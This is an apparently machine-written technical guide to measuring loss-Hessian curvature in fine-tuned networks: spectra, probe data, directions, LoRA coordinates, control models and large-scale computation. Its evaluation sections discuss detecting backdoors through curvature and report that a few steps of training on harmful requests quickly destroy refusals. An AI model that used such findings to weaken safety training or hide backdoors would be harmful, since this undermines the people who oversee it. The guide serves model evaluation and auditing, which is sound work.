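# Using loss-curvature probes to evaluate fine-tuned neural networks

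## What the loss Hessian measures in a fine-tuned model

A loss-curvature probe measures how sharply a neural network's loss bends when its weights move slightly away from a chosen setting. The weights are the adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that the network uses to compute its outputs. The loss is a single number that measures how badly those outputs fit a set of examples. The gradient of the loss, which is the list of its first derivatives with respect to the weights, points in the direction of steepest increase, so a training algorithm lowers the loss by repeatedly moving the weights in the opposite direction.

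Fine-tuning continues the training of a base model, such as a language model trained on a large body of web text, using a smaller or more specific dataset, such as solved maths problems. The probed point is the weight setting at which someone measures the curvature, usually the weights of the fine-tuned model. The probe data are the examples used to compute the loss for that measurement, and they may be the fine-tuning examples or quite different ones.

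### The loss around one setting of the weights

Let w be the weights at the probed point and δ a small change to them. The second-order Taylor expansion approximates the loss after the change:

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient at w, and H is the loss Hessian, a square matrix with one entry for every pair of weights. The entry for weights i and j is how fast the slope of the loss along weight i changes as weight j increases. With n weights, H has n² entries, so for a model with 7 billion weights it has about 49 quintillion. Researchers therefore multiply H by chosen vectors without writing out the full matrix.

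If fine-tuning has converged, the gradient on the fine-tuning data is close to zero, so the first-order term is negligible and the Hessian alone determines how the loss changes nearby. On other probe data, the gradient at the same weights can be large, and for small enough steps it then affects the loss more than the curvature does.

The curvature of the loss along a unit vector v is vᵀHv. Where the gradient is zero, moving a distance t along v changes the loss by about ½t²vᵀHv.

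### Eigenvalues, trace and spectrum

An eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction v for which Hv = λv, and its eigenvalue λ is the curvature along that direction. The Hessian is symmetric, so it has n mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, and the curvature along any other direction is a weighted average of their eigenvalues. The loss curves upward along eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues and downward along those with negative eigenvalues. A direction is flat if both its eigenvalue and the slope along it are near zero.

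Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and its loss is ½(100a² + b²). At the probed point, a = b = 0, the Hessian's eigenvectors lie along the two axes, with eigenvalues 100 and 1. A step of 0.1 along a raises the loss by 0.5, and one along b raises it by 0.005. A step of 0.1 along the diagonal raises it by about 0.25, because the curvature in that direction is the average of the two eigenvalues, 50.5.

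The most common summary is the largest eigenvalue λ, which many papers call sharpness. It is 100 in this example. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the worst-case curvature. The largest eigenvalue also limits the learning rate η, the multiplier on each step of gradient descent. On a purely quadratic surface that curves upward, gradient descent is stable only while η is at or below 2/λ, which is 0.02 in the example. At a learning rate of 0.03, each step multiplies a by −2, so a grows without bound while b shrinks towards zero.

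The largest eigenvalue measures curvature only in the steepest direction. The loss ½(100a² + 100b²) has the same largest eigenvalue as the example but no gentle direction. Training may also move very little along the steepest direction. When Kalra and colleagues trained small image classifiers on the whole dataset at every step, the largest eigenvalue climbed gradually, whereas the curvature along the update stayed almost constant early on and then jumped. The largest eigenvalue can also depend as much on the optimizer as on the task. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a 2021 finding by Cohen and others that full-batch gradient descent tends to push the largest eigenvalue up until it hovers near 2/η, where η is the learning rate.

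The trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues, 101 in the example. Dividing it by the number of weights gives the mean eigenvalue, which is the average curvature along a randomly chosen direction. In a real model, the largest eigenvalue can be far greater than the mean. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies a method that fine-tunes a language model by trying random changes to the weights and averaging them according to how well each scores. A bound based on worst-case curvature would rule out learning rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁷, yet runs succeeded at 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³. The paper explains this by saying that the mean eigenvalue is the curvature that matters for random perturbations. This can only be roughly right, because an update that improves the score must favor some direction at least slightly, but it does explain why the learning rates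 that worked were above the bound rather than below it.

The trace of the Hessian is the sum of its eigenvalues, so it doesn't show how they are distributed. Eigenvalues of 100 and −99 give the same trace as two eigenvalues of 0.5. A near-zero trace can therefore occur on an almost flat surface or at a steep saddle.

The spectrum, the full set of eigenvalues, corrects both omissions. Gabdullin (2024), in *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes*, prefers it because a large eigenvalue is of little use to an evaluator if it accounts for only a small share of the spectrum. But the spectrum doesn't include eigenvectors. The loss ½(a² + 100b²) has the same spectrum as the example, even though the sensitive and insensitive weights are swapped. An evaluator who wants to know which part of a network a curvature value applies to must also compute the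 eigenvectors.

### Two sources of curvature

Weights affect the loss only through the network's outputs, and the chain rule splits the Hessian accordingly. For a single example with outputs z₁, z₂ and so on,

H = JᵀAJ + Σₖ rₖ∇²zₖ

and the Hessian of the average loss is the average of this expression over the examples. J holds the first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and A the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The number rₖ is the slope of the loss in output k, and ∇²zₖ is the matrix of second derivatives of that output with respect to the weights.

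JᵀAJ, the Gauss-Newton term, is what the loss Hessian would be if the network's outputs were linear in its weights. The usual training losses, squared error and cross-entropy (the penalty for giving the right answer a low probability), are convex in the outputs, so this term has no negative eigenvalues. Any negative curvature therefore comes from the remaining sum, which contains the curvature of the outputs as functions of the weights. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, call that sum the nonlinear modeling error matrix. A plainer name is "output-curvature term."

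Many studies compute only the Gauss-Newton term and treat it as the Hessian. The two are equal if the outputs are linear in the weights, or if each example's loss is stationary in the outputs, so that every rₖ is zero. The rₖ can be nonzero even at a minimum of the average loss, because the weight gradients from different examples can cancel. For example, a model with one weight w might output w on one example, where the target is 2, and w² on another, where the target is 0.5. If the loss is half the squared error, the average loss has its only minimum at w = 1, where the model fits neither example. The curvature there is 3, with 2.5 from the Gauss-Newton term and 0.5 from the output-curvature term.

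Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, acknowledge the problem but argue that one can still drop the output-curvature term near a minimum if the slopes rₖ and the second derivatives of the outputs are uncorrelated. In the toy model they are correlated, and mathematically they could be in a large network too. Dauphin and colleagues have evidence that the term matters in practice. They trained image classifiers with ReLU and GELU activation functions, and both reached 76.8 per cent test accuracy on ImageNet. They then penalized large gradients during training, a method whose updates involve the Hessian. As the penalty grew stronger, accuracy rose up to a point with GELU and fell with ReLU. ReLU's second derivative is zero almost everywhere, so part of the output-curvature term is missing. The penalty worked better when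 they artificially gave ReLU a second derivative, and worse when they removed GELU's. These results are about training, and Dauphin and colleagues acknowledge that the term can become small late in it.

The better a fine-tuned model fits its data, the closer the slopes of the loss with respect to the logits are to zero. Under cross-entropy with one right answer, they reach zero only when the model gives that answer a probability of one. A classifier can come very near this on its own fine-tuning examples, but a language model cannot on ordinary text, where several next words are plausible.

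### What measured spectra look like

Most published spectra have many eigenvalues close to zero, which researchers call the bulk, and a few large positive ones, which they call the outliers. Sagun and colleagues computed exact spectra for small networks that learned to classify artificial data with 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 classes, and the number of outliers matched the number of classes each time. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) extends the finding to VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million weights. It attributes the outliers to the Gauss-Newton term and most of the bulk's energy to the output-curvature term.

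A simple count explains much of the pile-up of eigenvalues at zero. Each example can add at most as many nonzero eigenvalues to the Gauss-Newton term as the network has outputs. With 50,000 training examples and ten classes, the term has at most 500,000 nonzero eigenvalues, under 2 per cent of VGG11's 28 million eigenvalues. However, *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) argues that a non-trivial fraction of the Hessian's energy lies in its tiny eigenvalues, which the largest eigenvalue does not reflect.

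Fine-tuned language models only loosely match the pattern reported in earlier studies. Schioppa (2024), in *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape*, tracked Hessian spectra while fine-tuning RoBERTa and GPT-2L on a three-class task about sentence pairs and BART on summarization. Work on smaller networks had led him to expect two outliers for three classes. RoBERTa had six, counting every eigenvalue above a fifth of the largest, but that cut-off is a convention and the count depends on it. The gradient also aligned less with the outlier directions than earlier studies had reported, at 27 per cent for RoBERTa, 35 for GPT-2L and 8 for BART.

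The evidence on larger fine-tuned models is more limited. *Importance-Guided Basis Selection for Low-Rank Decomposition of Large Language Models* (2026) contains a spectrum of Llama 2-7B after fine-tuning on mathematical reasoning, in which the eigenvalues fall off roughly as a power law. The measurement is in transformed coordinates and sets all curvature between layers to zero, which is a serious simplification. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) tested this layer-by-layer approximation on a 1.3-billion-weight model in a code fine-tuning experiment and found errors larger than the quantity being approximated.

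Negative eigenvalues are common even after long training. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) reports some in VGG11 after hundreds of passes through its data. Cai and colleagues found them throughout the pre-training of language models with up to 787 million weights, though most were less than a tenth the size of the largest positive eigenvalue. The split of the Hessian implies that they should shrink as the fit improves, and in *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) their total size was proportional to the training loss.

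Fine-tuning does not always remove negative eigenvalues. In Schioppa's runs, the most negative eigenvalue shrank relative to the most positive one for GPT-2L and BART but stayed comparatively large for RoBERTa. The choice of fine-tuning data may matter too. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) compares three selections of examples from MNLI, a sentence-pair dataset, and examines the Hessian within a fixed set of 24 directions. Models trained on the balanced selection had no negative eigenvalues at the end of any of three runs, while those trained on the other two selections averaged 3.00 and 4.33. Because 24 directions are a tiny fraction of the weight space, this result does not show that the endpoint is a true minimum.

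A negative eigenvalue is also a less reliable guide to the wider loss surface than a large positive one. *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks* (2019) reports that the quadratic approximation stays accurate over long steps along the direction of greatest positive curvature but is very inaccurate along the most negative one. The approximation must eventually fail in a direction of negative curvature because it decreases without limit, which a real loss cannot do.

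Granziol and Juarev found very large negative Hessian eigenvalues when they probed OpenAI's open-weight model of about 120 billion weights on Wikipedia text. They take these values as a sign that the model has not memorized the text. They used only ten steps of their estimation method and did not know the model's training data, and they call the plot "only indicative". A simpler explanation is that training may never have minimized the loss on this text, in which case there is no reason to expect the weights to be at a minimum of it. The choice of examples matters even when the training data is known. For VGG11, the Hessian on test images differs clearly in magnitude from the Hessian on training images.

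### What people infer from curvature

Researchers draw four kinds of inference from these measurements. The oldest is about generalization. Researchers take low sharpness at the fine-tuned weights as a sign that the model will do well on new examples, based on the intuition that flatter minima generalize better, which Kalra and colleagues trace to work from 1997. The second is about internal structure. Researchers take sharp and flat directions to correspond to different things the network has learned, such as memorized items and widely shared skills. The third is about durability. Researchers use the curvature around a fine-tuned model to infer how much further training would disturb its behaviour, or how easily someone could undo it. The fourth is about hidden behaviour. Some researchers treat unusual curvature as a possible trace of a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when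 the input contains a particular trigger, or of another disposition that ordinary testing has missed.

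## Choosing the claim, the loss, the data and the points to probe

A fine-tuned model has no single Hessian, because the Hessian depends on the loss and the examples used to compute it. An evaluator therefore needs a definite claim before measuring anything. For example, the claim might be that a thousand more training steps on medical notes will leave a chatbot's refusals of dangerous requests intact. The evaluator should then measure the loss on refusals and probe the weights that the extra training would change, in the direction it would push them. The largest Hessian eigenvalue on the original fine-tuning data does not directly test this claim.

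### One model, many losses

Kalra and colleagues measured how much the choice of loss matters with the weights fixed at the pre-trained checkpoint of the open language model OLMo-2 7B. They computed a training update from a mixture of web text and maths. For each of several evaluation losses, they then found the smallest step along that update that raised the loss. The critical sharpness is two divided by that step. When the mixture was mostly maths, the critical sharpness was about ten times higher for web text than for the other tasks, although the weights and the update were the same. When the mixture was nearly all web text, it rose for maths and general-knowledge questions instead.

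Critical sharpness depends on the gradient as well as the curvature, so a tenfold gap in critical sharpness does not necessarily mean a tenfold gap in curvature. On a quadratic surface, critical sharpness along an update Δ is ΔᵀHΔ / Δᵀg, where g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the evaluation loss. A small gradient makes this ratio large even if the curvature is ordinary. A model that has just finished training on web text probably has a small gradient on web text, which may explain part of the gap.

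Many claims are about behaviour, such as whether a model answers correctly or refuses. To test such a claim with a curvature probe, an evaluator has to measure curvature on a smooth loss and check separately that this loss tracks the behaviour. A score that counts successes does not work, because a tiny change to the weights usually alters no answer, so the second derivative is zero. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found that benchmark scores stay constant over a region around a large model's weights and then collapse, whereas measures based on the probability of the right answer change smoothly.

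The examples matter as much as the type of loss.

| Probe data | Claims they can bear on | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning examples | How tightly the model fits its training data, and what it may have memorized | Behaviour on other inputs |
| Pre-training text | Whether further weight changes would damage general language skills | Skills the text does not exercise |
| Held-out examples of the same task | How weight changes would affect new cases of that task | Memorized training items, other tasks |
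| Dangerous requests paired with refusals | How easily weight changes would weaken refusals | Requests unlike those in the set |
| A small set the evaluator trusts | Ordinary behaviour of a model of unknown origin | Anything rare, including a backdoor's trigger |

The usual hypothesis about generalization is that the sharpness of the *training* loss predicts test error, so testing it means measuring sharpness on training data. An evaluator who has held-out examples can use them to measure test error directly. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) accordingly always measured sharpness on training examples, without the random crops and distortions that training often adds to images.

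They also compared only models with the same architecture, including width and depth, and measured them all on the same examples. Changing the architecture or the examples changes the loss surface, so a difference in sharpness then has no clear meaning. Even adding a classification layer during fine-tuning gives the model a different architecture from its base model, so this rule excludes comparing the two.

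In a small probe set, each example can also have a large effect on the measured curvature. In *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) studied nine language models with 82 million to 7 billion weights after 300 steps of fine-tuning on a mixture of five tasks, using a fixed set of 32 examples for most measurements. They combined each task's Hessian with another task's gradient to predict how much the order of two updates matters. When they used the same examples for the prediction and the updates, the two agreed almost perfectly, with a median ratio of 1.002. When they used separate samples for the prediction, the updates and the test of the effect on the tasks, the prediction failed. Precise agreement on one set of examples is therefore weak evidence about the next set, and an evaluator should repeat the measurement on separate samples.

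### Where in weight space to measure

The final weights are the obvious place to start because they are the model people will use, but the curvature there partly reflects how training ended. In OLMo-2 7B, Kalra and colleagues found that critical sharpness fell early in pre-training and then kept rising through the rest of training, as they expected because the developers were steadily lowering the learning rate. Two models trained on identical data could therefore end with different curvature because one team lowered the learning rate further.

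Measuring the base model on the same data shows how much of the curvature was there before fine-tuning. Measuring checkpoints, the copies of the weights that a developer saves during training, shows when it changed. A jump in curvature soon after the developer adds a new dataset would be more informative than a slow climb that follows the learning-rate schedule. Outside evaluators seldom have these checkpoints, and even a full set doesn't show what happened between saves.

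An evaluator who has only the base weights w₀ and the fine-tuned weights w₁ can still measure curvature at points w₀ + t(w₁ − w₀), with t between 0 and 1. These measurements show how curvature varies along the straight line between the two models. They don't reconstruct the training path, which usually isn't straight and may not pass through any of these points.

Random neighbours, made by adding noise to every weight, represent what most small changes would do. Chen and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights. They estimated with 99 per cent confidence that more than 90 per cent of random directions leave its score for refusing harmful requests unchanged when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight. Noise of that size moves the weights a long way, a total distance of about 840. But when they used optimization to find the most damaging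 direction, every capability they tested collapsed at the smallest step they tried. Random neighbours can therefore support a claim about accidental damage, but not about deliberate damage.

### Which directions to measure

Random directions miss the worst case because the curvature along each one is a weighted average of all the eigenvalues. With n weights, it stays close to their mean, tr(H)/n. *The Goldilocks zone* (Fort and Scherlis, 2019) shows that the variance of this curvature across random directions is only about 2‖H‖²/n², where ‖H‖² is the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The variance of the eigenvalues is roughly n/2 times larger. Suppose a network has a million weights, ten eigenvalues of 1,000 and all the others zero. Random directions would give curvatures of about 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.0045. An evaluator could try thousands of them without seeing any sign of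 a curvature of 1,000.

Random directions can also hide downward curvature. Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing High-Dimensional Loss Landscapes with Hessian Directions*, built a test function with a saddle that had 100 more positive eigenvalues than negative ones. Plots along two random directions often made the saddle look like a minimum. They recommend plotting along the eigenvectors with the most positive and most negative eigenvalues, and using random directions only to estimate the average curvature.

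Kiselev and Grabovoy (2026), in *Curvature-Aligned Probing for Local Loss-Landscape Stabilization*, make a more general case against isotropic probes, which sample all directions equally. They measure how the loss surface near a trained model changes when the training set gains one example, using the squared change in loss averaged over nearby settings of the weights. They argue that the meaning of this measure depends partly on which nearby settings are chosen, and that isotropic sampling mostly covers directions that contribute little. They instead sample only within the space spanned by the top few Hessian eigenvectors. On a language model with 107 million weights, a probe using fewer than one direction in a million gave almost the same value as the isotropic average for noise of up to 0.001 per coordinate, but the two values diverged sharply at 0.01.

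This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Their formula for the average is a², where a is the change in loss at the probed point itself, plus terms that shrink as the noise shrinks. For small enough noise, any choice of directions gives roughly a², so a match between two probes need not mean that the top eigenvectors account for the effect. They also prove that the top eigenvectors give the largest signal, but only if a is zero, the first-order term vanishes and the new example leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. The averaging argument is stronger support for the case against isotropic probing.

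Whether a direction matters also depends on the claim. Rounding the weights to save memory disturbs them in a roughly random way, so the average curvature is close to the right quantity for judging the effect of rounding. For a claim about further training, the update is a better direction to probe, since training may barely move the weights along the steepest direction. Most language-model training uses optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient using its recent history, so an evaluator who has only the released weights cannot reproduce the developer's next update exactly.

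The difference between the fine-tuned and base weights can be computed without a record of training. It gives the net change from fine-tuning, so opposite movements during training cancel out. Chen and colleagues moved the weights of Qwen2.5-7B along three such differences, after rescaling each to the length of their random perturbations. The direction towards the developer's own later version behaved much like a random one. The direction from a general instruction dataset lowered the scores sooner. The direction from ten steps of training on harmful requests quickly destroyed refusals but left the other capabilities intact. A probe along this last direction would have missed the damage to refusals if it had used only maths or code data.

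### Which weights to include

Measuring the curvature of one layer with the others held fixed takes less compute, and it suits a claim about changes to that layer alone. The layer's largest eigenvalue cannot exceed that of the whole network, and it may be much lower, because the direction of highest curvature can combine several layers. A low value in one layer therefore cannot show that the whole model is flat.

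LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a more awkward case. This common method for fine-tuning large models freezes a weight matrix W₀ and adds a learned product of two thin matrices, BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, this leaves about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. An evaluator can measure curvature with respect to the entries of B and A or with respect to the full matrix W₀ + BA, and the results can differ greatly. *FRoD* (2025) shows in its analysis of the LoRA Hessian that the curvature for one factor depends on the curvature for the full matrix multiplied by the other factor. LoRA training usually starts with one factor at zero, so the curvature for the other is zero at that point, however sharp the base model is. If the evaluator compares the base and fine-tuned models using curvature with respect to B and A, it will then appear to rise, but this is little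 evidence about the network itself.

The factors are not unique either. Suppose an adapter adds the product of two numbers, a and b, to a single frozen weight, and the loss is ½(ab − 1)². At a = b = 1, the largest eigenvalue is 2. At a = 10 and b = 0.1, the model computes the same function, but the largest eigenvalue is just over 100. The curvature with respect to the combined weight is 1 in both cases. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) reports a similar problem with gradients. Changing the factors without changing the model's weights altered gradient readings for individual adapter components by a median factor of 2.76.

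*A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* offers a partial solution. If training penalizes large factors and reaches a point where the gradient of the whole objective is zero, the two factors must be balanced, which rules out lopsided pairs like 10 and 0.1. Balanced full-rank factors can still differ by a rotation, but rotations leave the eigenvalues unchanged. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko accept the dependence on coordinates and describe their results as the geometry that the optimizer works in. That is reasonable for a claim about continuing the same LoRA training, but for a claim about the finished model, it is better to add the product of the factors to the frozen weights and measure curvature in the full weight space. *Flat-LoRA* (2024) warns that a solution that performs well in the adapter's coordinates can lie in a sharp region of that space, because the adapter reaches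 only a small part of it.

### When fine-tuning stops early

Developers often stop fine-tuning before the gradient reaches zero, since training longer can cost money or harm performance. The Hessian's eigenvalues still measure the curvature correctly at such a point. But many sharpness measures are based on how much the loss rises within a small distance ρ, which depends on the slope as well as the curvature.

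Andriushchenko and colleagues show that, for small ρ, the largest rise in loss within distance ρ is about ρ‖g‖ if the gradient g is not zero, and about ½ρ²λ at a minimum, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. These formulas leave out their scaling of perturbations to the size of each weight. If the gradient has length 0.1, λ is 100 and the gradient points along the steepest eigenvector, the slope contributes more than the curvature at any distance below 0.002, and four times as much at 0.0005. Two models with the same Hessian could therefore get very different sharpness values because one stopped training earlier.

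The slope cancels in an average over random perturbations, because each perturbation is as likely as its opposite. For noise of standard deviation ρ per weight, the average increase in loss is about ½ρ²tr(H). The slope also cancels along any unit direction v if we average L(w + ρv) and L(w − ρv), and subtracting L(w) from that average leaves about ½ρ²vᵀHv.

In fine-tuned language models, the slope can outweigh curvature over a wide range of distances. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko's models still had nonzero gradients on each task, and in the typical run of every model, the slope accounted for most of the change in loss along the gradient up to a distance of 0.01, the largest in their main tests. In the three models they examined over longer distances, the loss along random directions stayed flat up to distances about ten times as large. A worst-case measurement at a distance of 0.01 in these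 models would therefore mostly reflect the gradient. Reporting the gradient's length on the same examples lets readers check for this. In one set of experiments, Andriushchenko and colleagues kept only image classifiers with at most 1 per cent training error to reduce the slope's effect on the worst-case values.

### Control models

A curvature value for one fine-tuned model is hard to interpret without others to compare it with. The simplest control is the base model, if it has the same architecture. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko repeated their measurements on the base model and found that slope already dominated the effect of small changes before fine-tuning. Without this control, they could have attributed that result to fine-tuning.

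Sibling runs, which repeat the fine-tuning and change only the random seed, show how much curvature varies by chance. The seed sets the order of the data and the starting values of any new layer, which can greatly affect the resulting model. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured 50 copies of BERT, an older language model, that other researchers had fine-tuned on the same sentence-pair data with different seeds. The copies performed almost equally well on ordinary test examples, but accuracy on one category of harder examples ranged from 5 to 55 per cent across the wider set of runs they came from.

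A harmless fine-tune helps separate the effect of the suspect data from the effect of training itself. It should match the suspect run in number of steps, learning rate, batch size and trainable weights. Matching the learning rate is especially important. Among 71 fine-tuned versions of the image model CLIP, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness tended to be lower where the learning rate had been higher. A suspect model trained at a lower learning rate than its controls could look unusually sharp for that reason alone. If the developer has not disclosed the settings, the controls need to cover a plausible range of them.

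Suppose five harmless runs, differing only in seed, have largest eigenvalues of 80, 92, 99, 108 and 120, and a suspect model has 115. The suspect's value is uninformative, because one of the harmless runs reached 120. Even 125 would be weak evidence, because a sixth harmless run would have a one in six chance of being the highest. To lower that chance to one in twenty, the evaluator would need nineteen harmless runs, all with values below the suspect's.

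## Computing curvature in large networks

Comparing one suspect model with nineteen controls requires twenty curvature measurements, so the computing resources each one needs matter. Most practical methods use Hessian-vector products, each the result of multiplying the Hessian by a single vector. For a model with 7 billion weights, each vector takes 28 gigabytes at four bytes per entry.

### Hessian-vector products

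Double backpropagation computes the product Hv exactly, apart from rounding. Backpropagation is the standard algorithm for computing a gradient by working backwards through the network's operations. An evaluator runs it once to get the gradient g, takes the dot product of g with a fixed vector v, and runs it again to differentiate gᵀv with respect to the weights. The resulting derivatives are the entries of Hv.

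The loss ½(3a² + 2ab + b²) has a Hessian with rows (3, 1) and (1, 1). Its gradient is (3a + b, a + b), and the dot product of the gradient with v = (1, 1) is 4a + 2b. The derivatives of this dot product with respect to a and b are 4 and 2, and multiplying the Hessian by v also gives (4, 2).

In theory, a Hessian-vector product takes the same order of compute as a gradient. Dagréou, Ablin and colleagues found in *How to compute Hessian-vector products?* that JAX and PyTorch can achieve this in practice. Memory is the bigger problem, because the software has to keep the intermediate results of the first backward pass to differentiate through them.

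The alternative is to take finite differences of gradients:

Hv ≈ [∇L(w + εv) − ∇L(w − εv)] / 2ε

Here ε is a small step. This method requires computing two ordinary gradients and does not require the software to compute second derivatives, but the result is approximate and depends on ε.

### Fast attention and sharded weights

Language models use an operation called attention, which scores every pair of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) in a text, so the table of scores grows with the square of the text's length. FlashAttention, a widely used GPU program for attention, computes the table in small blocks and never stores all of it. Its backward pass is also hand-written, so PyTorch can't differentiate it again unless someone writes code for the second derivative. Kalra and colleagues note that such code is usually missing.

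An evaluator can switch to plain attention, but only for short texts. In *FlashBoB*, Givans, Crawshaw and Liu (2026) tried double backpropagation through one attention layer of GPT-2 Small with four texts at a time, and an 80-gigabyte GPU ran out of memory when the texts were 8,192 tokens each. At that length, one table of attention scores for the four texts and the layer's 12 heads has 3.2 billion entries, or about 13 gigabytes at four bytes each, and the calculation needs several such tables.

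Their program, FlashBoB, recomputes the table block by block and carries over only two extra numbers per token for each attention head. It handled 262,144 tokens on the same GPU. On ten complete models, it made training steps that use second derivatives 1.6 to 3.8 times faster than the fastest exact alternative that fitted in memory. Attention is therefore no longer a good reason to rule out exact products, although other hand-written parts of a model may still lack second derivatives.

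Large models raise a separate difficulty because their weights don't fit on one GPU. A common solution, Fully Sharded Data Parallelism (FSDP), gives each GPU a share of the weights and assembles each layer only when the calculation reaches it. According to Granziol and Juarev, standard routines for Hessian-vector products typically force the GPUs to assemble all the weights at once, which defeats the purpose of splitting them. Another exact method pushes the direction v forward through the network alongside the data, but *Large Scale Diffusion Distillation via Score-Regularized Continuous-Time Consistency* (2025) reports that PyTorch's built-in operator for this did not support FSDP either.

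Finite differences avoid both obstacles. In Granziol and Juarev's version, each GPU adds its share of εv to its own weights, and the GPUs compute a gradient in the usual way. They then shift the weights to w − εv, compute a second gradient, subtract it from the first and divide by 2ε, and they restore the original weights. For a 32-billion-weight Qwen model and 64 texts of 1,024 tokens, one Hessian-vector product took 9.4 seconds on eight GPUs.

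### Choosing the finite-difference step

If the finite-difference step ε is too large, the loss is no longer close to quadratic over that distance. For the loss w⁴ at w = 1, the true curvature is 12, but the formula gives 12 + 4ε², or 12.04 for a step of 0.1. If the step is too small, the two gradients are nearly equal and their difference is mostly rounding error, which is magnified when divided by 2ε. In 32-bit arithmetic, a step of 10⁻⁶ could make the same estimate wrong by about 0.5.

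Granziol and Juarev show that the bias grows as ε² and the rounding error as 1/ε. To balance the two, they recommend steps of 10⁻³ to 10⁻² in 32-bit arithmetic and about 10⁻¹ in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Smaller steps worked better in their own test on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The spectrum had clear outliers for steps between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ but looked like that of a random matrix at both 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻². Their formula for the best step gives only an order of magnitude, because it depends on derivatives that nobody has measured. An evaluator should therefore try several steps and look for a range over which the result barely changes.

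Their error bound also leaves out the rounding when the GPUs add εv to the weights. A unit vector over n weights has entries of about 1/√n, so in Pythia-160M a step of 10⁻⁵ changes a typical weight by only 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Near 0.02, a plausible size for a weight, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 2 × 10⁻⁹ apart. Most weights of that size would not change, which may partly explain why the smallest step failed.

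A finite difference gives exactly the average of Hv along the segment from w − εv to w + εv, which can differ from Hv at w itself. Suppose the loss is ½x² + 0.001 sin(100x). The ripple is only 0.001 high, but it makes the curvature vary between −9 and 11. A step much longer than the ripple's wavelength gives a value close to 1. That value may be more useful for predicting the effect of a large weight change, but an evaluator who reports it should also report the step size.

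### Power iteration for the largest eigenvalue

Power iteration starts with a random vector v, multiplies it by the Hessian H, rescales the result to length one and repeats. Each multiplication stretches the vector most along the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in size, so the vector gradually aligns with that eigenvector. After each rescaling, vᵀHv estimates the eigenvalue.

For the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 1), starting from (1, 0), the successive estimates of the largest eigenvalue are 3, 3.4 and 3.414, and the true value is 3.4142. Real networks can take much longer, and Kalra and colleagues warn that methods of this kind can need hundreds of iterations and sometimes fail to converge. When the top two eigenvalues are close, the eigenvector estimate suffers more than the eigenvalue estimate. If they are 100 and 99, for example, the eigenvalue estimate can settle between them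 long before the vector stops changing direction.

Power iteration can also converge to a negative eigenvalue if that eigenvalue has the largest absolute value. This was unlikely in the language models that Cai and colleagues studied, because the models' negative eigenvalues were comparatively small, but it can happen in other networks. If the result μ is negative, the evaluator can run power iteration again on H − μI, where I is the identity matrix, and add μ to the new result to get the largest eigenvalue of H.

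Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Robustness*, used 50 iterations with batches of 512 images to compare fine-tuned versions of CLIP, an image-and-text model. Their table puts the largest eigenvalue of one version at 3.3 × 10⁴, but their text gives 3.3 × 10³. The ratios between versions are the same in both places, so readers can compare the versions with each other but can't compare the values with those in other papers.

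### Lanczos quadrature for the spectrum

Power iteration keeps only the latest vector, while the Lanczos method uses the whole sequence. For the same number of matrix-vector products, Lanczos usually gives better estimates of the outermost eigenvalues, both positive and negative.

1. Pick a random unit vector q₁ and compute Hq₁.
2. Record α₁ = q₁ᵀHq₁ and subtract α₁q₁ from Hq₁. Record the length β₁ of what is left, and divide by it to get the next unit vector, q₂.
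3. Repeat with q₂ and its successors, each time subtracting the parts of the product that lie along the current vector and the one before it.
4. After m steps, build a small m-by-m matrix T with the α values on the diagonal and the β values on either side of it. Its eigenvalues approximate the outermost eigenvalues of H.

Stochastic Lanczos quadrature estimates the Hessian's whole spectrum from the eigenvalues of T, the tridiagonal matrix that the Lanczos algorithm produces. It weights each eigenvalue by the square of the first entry of its unit eigenvector. Averaging the resulting distributions over several random starting vectors estimates what share of the Hessian's eigenvalues lies near each value.

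On the two-by-two matrix, starting from (1, 0) gives the eigenvalues 3.41 and 0.59 with weights of 0.85 and 0.15. Starting from (0, 1) gives the same eigenvalues with the weights swapped. The weights average to one half for each eigenvalue, which is correct because the matrix has one of each. In a large network, fifty steps summarize billions of eigenvalues with fifty numbers. That is usually enough to locate outliers and show the rough shape of the bulk, but not to resolve detail close to zero.

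Matrix-vector products take almost all the computing time. When Granziol and Juarev ran Lanczos on a 7-billion-weight model, everything else added 1.3 per cent. Ten starting vectors with fifty steps each need 500 products, which take about 80 minutes at 9.4 seconds each. Testing a suspect model and nineteen controls of that size takes a little over a day on eight GPUs.

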